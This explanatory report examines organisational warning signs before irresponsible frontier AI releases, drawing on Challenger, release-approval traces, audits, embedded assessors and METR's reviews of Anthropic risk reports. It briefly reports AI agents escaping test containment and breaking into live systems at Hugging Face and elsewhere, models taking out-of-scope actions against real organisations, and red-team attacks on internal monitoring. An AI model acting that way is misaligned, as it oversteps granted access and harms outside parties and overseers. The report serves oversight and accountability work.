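# Organisational warning signs of irresponsible AI deployment and how to find them

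## What a warning sign is, and why careful people miss it

Companies that build large AI models decide, several times a year, whether a new model is safe enough to deploy. When they decide badly, the trouble may have been visible for months in the way the company works. Perhaps nobody was responsible for the decision, or testing stopped early, or the launch date stayed fixed regardless of what the testers found, or an employee wrote a worried memo and got no answer. Warning signs like these are observable features of how a team works that are more common before irresponsible deployments than before responsible ones. The people who look for them include board members, auditors, regulators, journalists and the companies' own staff. Few of them can judge a model's inner workings, but they can ask who signed which documents and when.

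### From training to release

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well on large amounts of data, and saves versions, called checkpoints, along the way. The checkpoint that testers examine may differ from the one that customers get. Staff then run evaluations, which are planned tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. The company's safety framework, a published set of rules, lists the risks to test for and the conditions for going ahead. A named person or body decides whether to release the model, and the company publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

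OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the order of events clearly. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applies the framework to three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

1. Staff run automated evaluations, compare the scores with levels they fixed in advance, and compile a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold. It can ask for a deeper study, such as attacks by human experts or work by outside evaluators.
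3. For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguard against each, how well it works, and the risk that remains.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or proposes stronger ones.
5. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees these decisions and can delay a release, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025).
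6. The company publishes its findings, as it promised to do for each frontier model in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

So the advisory group only makes recommendations. The threshold for "severe harm" is also high. OpenAI defines it as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and handles smaller harms elsewhere.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the work differently. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, are normally told afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic publishes its overall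 Risk Reports every three to six months, so a model released between two reports may come with only its system card, unless it is capable enough to need its own analysis.

A company's safety rules can change. OpenAI's 2025 framework stated that the company had no model at "Critical", its top danger level. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached that level for cyberattacks and needed stronger safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Anyone examining a release therefore needs the version in force on the day of the decision. Some of these rules also carry legal weight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) ties the company's practices to California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

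In this report, "deployment" covers public release, staged release, and any internal use or testing that can affect people outside the organisation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* has separate stages for research, internal deployment and external deployment, and work at any of these stages can harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their containment during an evaluation and broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) treats that incident as evidence that the danger is no longer hypothetical.

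### Judging a release by what people could have known

A deployment is irresponsible when a developer puts a model to use without the checks that its own rules, the law or the foreseeable risk called for. The definition leaves out harm because harm depends partly on luck, and because people who know the outcome tend to think it was obvious all along (hindsight bias).

One invented company spends ten weeks testing a coding model. Its staff test the exact version customers will get, pay outsiders to attack it, and fix the flaws that turn up. A named executive reads the full results before signing the release. A month later, criminals combine the model with an unpublished technique and shut down a hospital's computers. A second invented company plans three weeks of tests on whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. After a rival announces a launch, the testers get four days and work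 on an old checkpoint. The head of product ships the model on Friday, and nobody ever tries to misuse it.

The company with the four-day test acted irresponsibly, although it harmed nobody. The company with the coding model did harm but acted responsibly. That second verdict would change if a security researcher had described the criminals' technique at a conference that spring, because the company should then have tested for it, and "we didn't know" would be a poor answer. The standard is therefore foreseeable risk rather than risk that managers actually foresaw, which would reward companies for not looking. The company's own rules can't be the only standard either, since a developer could write rules too loose to break. Deciding what was foreseeable takes judgement, and fair-minded examiners will sometimes disagree.

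Safety engineers make a similar distinction. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) separate hazards, the conditions that can lead to a loss, from the losses themselves. They note that many accidents happen while every part of a system works as intended. They also say investigators should presume that the people involved acted in good faith on the information they had.

The four-day test is a warning sign, though it may not be a violation or a cause of anything. If the company's framework sets no minimum time for testing, nobody broke a rule, and the model might have passed the full three weeks. Violations can also be trivial, like a form that arrives two days late. Causes are harder to identify. Kroll and colleagues describe accidents as the result of several factors in combination, which may have no single root. Their list of organisational preconditions for disaster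 includes cultures of "no bad news", permanent rush work, weak internal controls and poor communication, and they think people in the technology industry will recognise all of them. They may be right, but a list drawn from disasters is not enough to show how often the same features are present and no disaster follows.

### How damage became normal at NASA

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and developed an explanation of why competent people see such signs and carry on. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in its booster rockets, called O-rings, failed in the cold. Vaughan had set out to study misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that, from the official report, calculating managers seemed to have acted recklessly.

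Vaughan changed her mind after studying a collection of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. She reports in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that managers' actions the presidential commission had called rule violations had complied with NASA's rules. The trouble had built up over nearly ten years, through steps that were each reasonable given the one before. At first the engineers predicted no anomalies in the boosters. When some boosters came back damaged, the engineers treated the damage as a raised risk, studied it, fixed what looked like a local cause, and calculated that the seals could tolerate what remained. Most flights then came back without damage. When new damage appeared, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with their original expectation of none.

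Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which a departure from a safety standard comes to seem normal because nothing bad has followed yet. Here it was the boosters that departed from the standard. The staff followed the rules, and doing so reassured them that they had judged the risk correctly.

The evening before the launch, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold forecast by telephone. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. They had hurried to finish before midnight, when costly launch preparations would begin, and had faxed their charts without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors in the charts and harshly criticised them. Thiokol's managers then muted the line, overruled their engineers and recommended a launch, which went ahead the next day at 36°F. Nobody at the other sites knew that the engineers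 still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites expected a cancellation. One participant feared a catastrophe but said nothing, because NASA's customs governed who could speak in these discussions.

Afterwards, two of the commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a clear link. The engineers had the data all along, but nobody had put it in one chart.

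### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from the literature on accidents like this one and argue that all four now operate at AI companies.

Production pressure comes from schedules, rivals or revenue, and it makes safety work look like delay. It mainly shifts the burden of proof onto people with safety concerns. NASA engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by January 1986 they had to show that it was unsafe. Similarly, a tester at an AI company may have to prove that a model is dangerous before anyone will delay the launch. Vaughan adds that the pressure influenced engineers as well as managers, before they consciously weighed the tradeoffs. On the night before the Challenger launch, for example, Thiokol's engineers set their own deadline. Staff may therefore truthfully tell an examiner that nobody pressured them, even if production pressure influenced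 their decisions.

False assurance from past success means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the *Challenger* commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, according to *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer. When an AI model passes its evaluations and nothing goes wrong after release, people tend to think this validates both the model and the tests. Past success is weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for the shuttle, because each new model can do things the last one could not.

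Structural secrecy means that division of labour and layers of management keep information from the people who could act on it, without anyone hiding anything. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers relied on briefings and could challenge only what the briefers showed them. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, had long used informal workarounds for small faults, which they did not systematically report. Safety researchers, product teams and executives at AI companies work separately and have different incentives, and a finding can be recorded without changing a decision.

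Oversight loses its independence when overseers grow close to the organisations they check. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator, whose managers overruled their own engineers. Barkett and colleagues consider this loss of independence perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms in AI, since developers write their own frameworks, run the evaluations and judge the results. "Erosion" is an odd word for it in AI, though, because outside oversight is only now taking shape, whereas Boeing's regulator had decades of authority to lose.

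Their evidence about the accidents is much stronger than their evidence about AI companies. They support the claim that the burden of proof has shifted in AI mostly with general writing on AI races, and they cite no records of an actual release decision, so the mechanisms are best read as a guide to where to look for warning signs.

### Managers who knew, and managers who drifted

The rival explanation, which is simpler and more popular, is that managers are "amoral calculators" who knowingly trade safety for gain and break the rules whenever the expected benefit exceeds the expected penalty. Some managers do act this way. Executives in an American price-fixing case admitted that they had known they were breaking the law. Ford officials weighed the cost of redesigning the Pinto against the cost of deaths, at $200,000 a life, and kept building the car. But Vaughan reports that the criminologist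 Peter Grabosky found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only 2 of the 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies that he analysed. The ratio may be different in AI companies. Vaughan accepts that calculation happens, but she suspects that even the Ford officials may have been following what their industry regarded as good business.

An examiner would look for different evidence under each of the two views. If managers made a calculated choice, somebody knew, and the knowledge probably left a trace, such as a cost estimate or a message about what to leave out of the system card. The examiner then needs to establish who knew what and how they stood to gain. If managers drifted, no such document exists. The evidence is spread across ordinary documents, and the examiner can find it by comparing the last several releases for changes in the days of testing, the thresholds, the exceptions,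 and the words staff used for the same anomaly. Vaughan trusts records made at the time more than interviews, because people often cannot describe the forces that shaped their choices. Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), likewise want auditors to check whether a company actively looks for hidden faults, as well as whether it has policies.

The side-by-side comparison should come first because it shows when a manager has loosened a threshold, whether or not they did so deliberately. A search for incriminating memos catches only the deliberate cases, so finding none does little to clear a company.

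### How far the comparison with AI goes

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their analogy. They chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them so fully, which helps explain how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. The full record of a drift exists only after the disaster. Until then, resignations by safety staff and repeated changes to safety frameworks are equally consistent with a company that is drifting and one that is learning under difficult conditions. An engineer can also hold and measure an O-ring, while it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a fault at all. AI developers worry about these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, although Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help much if the structure stays the same. They also analyse companies and governments together,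 despite their different incentives.

They do offer one partial test, which is whether a company changes its rules in response to new safety information, as a learning company should, or in response to competitors, as a drifting one would. Anthropic's February 2026 revision shows how hard this test is to apply. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a careful developer that pauses may leave the lead to careless ones. That reasoning concerns competitors, which suggests drift, but the revision also introduced the Risk Reports and a process for outside review, which are signs of learning. Telling the two apart therefore requires a long series of revisions.

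### Five checks

An examiner can turn all this into five checks, in roughly this order.

1. Who decides? Find the person or body that could have stopped the release, and see whether they answer to whoever owns the launch date.
2. What did the testers test? Establish which checkpoint they used, how long they had, and whether they finished before the decision. A good record with earlier models does not count as a test of this one.
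3. What set the date? Look for the event that fixed it, such as a rival's launch or a promise to investors, and for what the company dropped to meet it.
4. What happened to warnings? Follow each one from the person who raised it to the person who could act on it, and note where it stopped or shrank to a line in a summary.
5. Did the company keep its public promises? Compare the framework in force on the day with what staff actually did, and then compare that framework with the one before it.

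## Where the evidence comes from and how far to trust it

Most of the evidence an examiner needs for these five checks comes from the company's own files. When judging an account based on those files, it helps to know who decided what the investigators could see and who could edit the account before anyone else read it.

| Evidence | Who controls access | Who can edit the result | What it shows well | What it tends to miss |
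|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company post-mortem | The company | The company | The technical sequence of events | Management decisions, and files nobody searched |
| Review by a hired law firm | The company, as client | The firm writes, but the client usually decides what to publish | Who knew what, and when | Questions outside the firm's instructions |
| Official investigation | Investigators with legal powers | The agency | Conflicts between accounts | Near misses, and anything recent |
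| Court filings and sworn testimony | The parties and the judge | Each side, for its own filings | Internal messages and dates | Context that would help the other side |
| Embedded assessor | The company, by agreement | The assessor, subject to redaction | Gaps between public and private evidence | Whatever the company declines to share |
| Leak or whistleblower | The source | The source and the journalist | Warnings that managers ignored | The rest of the file |
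| Scored comparison of public documents | Anyone | The scorers | Missing or weakened promises | What staff actually do |
| Interviews | The interviewee, and often the employer | The interviewer | Informal habits, and reasons nobody wrote down | Pressure that people did not notice |

### Accounts the company controls

A post-mortem is an organisation's own account of why an incident happened. Its writers have the logs and can talk to the people who built the system, so they can usually reconstruct the technical events better than an outsider. But they also choose what to investigate, and they can miss things even when they aren't trying to hide them.

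In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Staff had found the incidents with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts of runs in which models also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August, while assembling material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

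The July account was incomplete, though nothing suggests it was dishonest. The gap was discovered because someone had to prepare files for an outsider. Before relying on a post-mortem's statement that there were no other cases, an examiner should therefore ask how the company searched and which files it left out.

Sometimes a second organisation describes the same event. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 43 tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills, and in nine of them the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside a separate report from the Institute. Two accounts are better evidence than one, but both organisations had their own conduct to defend. Anthropic had trained the model, and the Institute had deliberately left internet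 access on, which was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's account is also about the model's behaviour, whereas an examiner of organisations would want to know who approved the set-up and whether anybody objected.

A hired law firm can see more of a company than most outsiders can, because the client gives it access to email and staff, and lawyers are good at establishing who knew what and when. But the client sets the questions, pays the bill and normally decides whether anyone else reads the answers. Cruise, a robotaxi company, however, published the report its law firm wrote after a 2023 crash. When a company publishes only its own summary of such a report, an examiner should treat the summary as a company statement and ask for the letter that set out the firm's instructions.

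### Accounts other people control

Investigators with legal powers, such as the US transport safety board that examined Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, can demand documents and question reluctant witnesses. They usually start after someone has been hurt, so they rarely examine near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). Their conclusions can also be weaker than their evidence, as Vaughan found with the *Challenger* report, so the exhibits are worth reading.

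A legal complaint, such as California's against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, contains one side's allegations, and the plaintiff has picked the facts that help its case. The emails and slides attached to a filing are better evidence than the argument around them. Lying in sworn testimony carries a penalty, but a witness can still truthfully say they don't remember.

Leaks have the opposite weakness to post-mortems, because a critic of the company selects the documents. A genuine leaked memo proves that somebody raised a concern, but the concern may have been mistaken or resolved soon afterwards, so the examiner also needs to see the reply. The absence of leaks is very weak evidence that all is well, because staff who speak out risk their jobs and sometimes a lawsuit.

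In scored comparisons, analysts grade companies' published safety rules against a common list. They need no permission to do this, and repeating it takes few resources. The comparisons are good for spotting a promise that one company makes and another doesn't. But they cover only the written rules, so a company can score well even if its staff ignore them.

Interviews can fill that gap if the examiner asks about events instead of opinions. "What happened after you sent the report on 3 May?" is a much better question than "Is the safety culture good?" People are poor at estimating broad effects, even when they are candid. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR, which had much more evidence, judged that the company was improving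 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, and an examiner who treats a staff survey as a measurement of the company would confuse them. One researcher made the more useful remark that staff had once left some experiments undone, since setting up a single idea meant one or two days of work.

### What a proper audit would involve

No source in the table combines wide access with freedom to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a profession of auditors who would have both, or nearly both. They would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

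The auditors would interview staff and see non-public material, including model internals, training processes, governance records, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. How much they see would depend on the audit's scope and how much confidence its readers need. To protect secrets, a few members of the team could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

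The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier developers.
- **AAL-2** brings more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the whole company. They want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.
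- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** would leave fewer assumptions unexamined, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

No audit available today can therefore rule out the possibility that a company fooled its auditors, even if they are excellent. Readers of a favourable report should keep that in mind.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the organisation because a sound test of one component can support a false conclusion about the whole. They call this an abstraction error. For example, testers may show that the released model is safe while staff run a more capable one internally with little supervision. Written policies cover some of this, but whether staff follow them under pressure depends on the company's habits. The proposal therefore includes periodic deep assessments of governance and safety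 culture, extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of things that change daily. A finding would lapse when its assumptions stopped being true.

Some of the people behind the proposal have a stake in it. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and his many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies. But the proposed safeguards against conflicts of interest are fairly strict. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor.

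Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, and worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies do not make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. This is a serious problem for an audit of the risk itself, but much less of a problem for the checks in this report, because an auditor needs no new science to establish who signed a release, which checkpoint the testers used and when they finished.

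### Assessors inside the companies

In 2026 two companies began to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access similar to that of the company's own staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised the arrangement in September and compared it to the supervisors who work inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. The team's six members use company equipment, internal tools and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or rivals, so it wants outsiders to see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

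OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar terms for publication. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, and OpenAI's assessors publish independently. Anthropic can make only narrow redactions, and OpenAI can remove only confidential information. OpenAI can also request a delay, which might matter more than it appears to, because a report published after a launch cannot influence the decision to launch. Each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope, so an examiner should find out what it excludes. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

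These terms are clearly better than the ones just before them. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release that September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one staff interview. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. A reader who saw only the system card might have mistaken the summary for an independent report.

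Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not withdraw. METR itself has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

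Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic can end this arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors. The argument about independence is harder to settle. METR does not seem to rely on fees from the companies. Its work on Mythos 5.1 was unpaid, and its *Updates* reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But METR depends on the companies for access and acknowledges that they have also given it free use of their models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

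Embedded assessors' published findings count in their favour. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. An examiner can therefore use embedded assessors' reports as evidence, since they can be a good source of it even where they are weak regulators.

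### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews are the best available evidence of what outside reviewers learn from access to unpublished material, because several compare what Anthropic published with what it kept private. METR first made this comparison in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers intended. The argument has eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they conceal. Another is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, unnoticed by staff, is "very unlikely". Others are about safeguards, such as the claim that monitoring and restrictions would probably contain the known kinds of misbehaviour.

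In October, three METR researchers examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the employee-like access that the company announced that month. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept its conclusions.

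Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July 2026 was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

That disagreement about reasons matters for later models. Safeguards that work may also keep the next model safe, but the argument that a model isn't capable enough to do great harm gets weaker with every upgrade. A board member who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

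Access to the internal report made the biggest difference on monitoring. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders still cannot check METR's reading because the examples remain private.

In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, but found the report's evidence inadequate. That evidence included a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions and a slanted set-up, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations.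 METR also published a second version of the review that anticipated corrections by Anthropic.

By November METR had far more evidence. Brinsa reports that from 12 August to 29 October Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers, though the company could decline individual requests. In its public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its own research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in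 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This deeper access came with heavier redactions. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

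Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, and defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive. That may well be true, but a company would also say this if the details were merely embarrassing. METR could tell the difference because it had seen the details, but its readers have to trust its judgement.

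### What to ask for

An examiner with access should request at least the following:

1. The record of the release decision, showing who approved it, when, what they had read, and which version of the safety framework applied.
2. The test plan and full results, with start and end dates, and proof of which checkpoint the testers used and which one customers got.
3. The internal risk assessment next to the public version, with a reason for every difference that affects a conclusion.
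4. Raw transcripts and monitoring alerts, including near misses, and a description of how staff searched them.
5. Every version of the launch schedule, and the messages that explain the changes.
6. Written safety concerns from staff, together with the replies.
7. Private interviews with people the examiner chooses, including some who have left.
8. A written right to tell readers what the company refused, redacted or delayed.

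A company can reasonably refuse to hand over copies of sensitive files, because copies can leak. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Reading the files on the company's premises usually addresses this risk, so a company that also refuses this should have to explain why.

An outsider has to make do with less:

1. Archived copies of the safety framework, including the one in force on the day of release.
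2. The system card and any risk report, with their publication dates set against the release date.
3. The terms of each outside review, covering who paid, who could edit, veto or delay it, and what the reviewers could not see.
4. Exhibits from court cases and official investigations.
5. The company's written answers to two questions: who approved the release, and did the testers examine the same checkpoint that customers received?

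A company can answer both questions in a couple of sentences without revealing trade secrets. If it declines, the examiner should report that.

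## Finding out who can stop a release

A developer's chart of who approves a model is weak evidence of who could stop its release, because people can hold a veto for years without feeling free to use it. An examiner learns more by tracing the approvals for one past release.

### The approval trace

1. Choose one past release. The examiner should pick it, not the company. A minor release often reveals more than a flagship model, since staff take the most care when they expect attention.
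2. List every approval the release needed under the rules in force that day. The safety framework will supply some of these, and the rest come from privacy and security policies, contracts with partners, and whatever the engineers' own tools require before a change goes live.
3. Write a person's name and a date beside each approval.
4. Ask who could have refused, and what would have happened next. Would the launch have stopped, or could somebody have overruled the refusal?
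5. Find the last time anyone did refuse. A delay counts, and so does a condition that cost the product team something.

Suppose an invented company has added a voice feature to its chatbot, and the trace comes out like this:

| Approval | Who gave it, and when | Effect of a refusal | Last refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A named lawyer, 3 March | Launch stops | January, when the lawyer held back another feature for two weeks |
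| Security | A named engineer, 4 March | Launch stops, unless the technology chief overrules | None in two years |
| Safety | "The committee", 6 March | None, because the committee only advises | None |
| Launch | The head of product, 6 March | Launch stops | None |

Of the four approvers, only the privacy lawyer has shown that a refusal can stop a release. The head of product was the only person who could have refused on safety grounds, but had also set the launch date and signed on the same day the committee gave its advice.

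A reviewer who has never refused anything may still be effective, because product teams may consult reviewers early and fix problems before the formal meeting. In that case, successive drafts of the launch plan will show changes that the reviewers asked for. If the first draft and the final version match every time, the reviewers are probably approving whatever reaches them.

### How unclear ownership shows

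One sign is a committee that approves releases with no one member responsible for the decision. The minutes record that "the committee agreed", and no rule covers what happens when members disagree. Each member can then assume that a colleague has looked at the difficult part. A simple test is to ask three members separately who made the decision, because three different answers mean that nobody was responsible for it.

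Another warning sign is a safety team that can only advise. This is not a fault if leaders must approve or reject the advice, as at OpenAI, because an outsider then knows whom to ask. Advice becomes worthless when leaders can ignore it without documenting it, so an examiner should request every recommendation against going ahead, along with how leaders responded. Sometimes the safety role doesn't exist, as at Uber's self-driving unit, which had no dedicated safety manager at the time of its fatal crash.

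Ownership is also unclear when changes reach users without review, or when executives disagree about whether a release needed it. Both problems arose with the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with its largest investor, Microsoft.

### Microsoft's test in India

Microsoft described the board in 2023 in material for the British government. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds. If a model reached one, they would review it jointly before its first release or before either company built it into a product. They had set up the process in 2021 and used it for several models, including GPT-4.

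In 2022, before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft tested it on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The fullest account is an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied the test and later confirmed it.

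The users were ordinary members of the public. Fortune (2023) reported that one of them, in India, complained about the chatbot's behaviour on 23 November 2022, about a week before ChatGPT came out. The complaint doesn't prove that GPT-4 was involved, because Microsoft said in February 2023 that it had been testing a chatbot in India since late 2020, using earlier models. Semafor criticised the company at the time for not disclosing the Indian tests sooner.

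OpenAI's own directors seem to have learned about Microsoft's test late. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*'s Keach Hagey, says that Altman, the chief executive, did not tell them Microsoft had run the test without approval. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, gave evidence about the test in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit in which co-founder Elon Musk accused Altman and others of abandoning the company's charitable mission. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her view that the model posed little risk but that skipping the review set a bad precedent. Her view seems right. Nobody has linked the test to serious harm, but in Vaughan's account of the shuttle boosters, the first departures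 were also small and did no damage.

The fourth step of the trace shows that OpenAI's objection did not stop the release, because Microsoft had its own copy of the model and its own search engine to put it in. The board's refusal would have worked only if someone inside Microsoft had enforced it. An examiner should therefore ask who has the technical ability to put a model in front of users, and then check that each of those people needs approval to do so.

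The limited test was a deployment under this report's definition, because people outside both companies were using the model. Microsoft might have argued that it was not a "release". Microsoft wrote the description quoted above a year later, and the wording in force in 2022 may have been looser.

The same winter, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to Hagey's reporting. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one. Whatever the explanation, a director who wants to know what a review body approved should read that body's records rather than rely on an executive's summary.

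### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper successor to GPT-4, in November 2023. There was later a dispute in Musk's lawsuit over whether the Deployment Safety Board had to review the model.

The main witness was Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. In a deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had been the company's general counsel. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she found that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". She said no when asked whether Altman had told the truth. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board's review.

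Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert on nonprofits, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was giving an opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume, and Murati contradicted one of them when she testified that the review took place.

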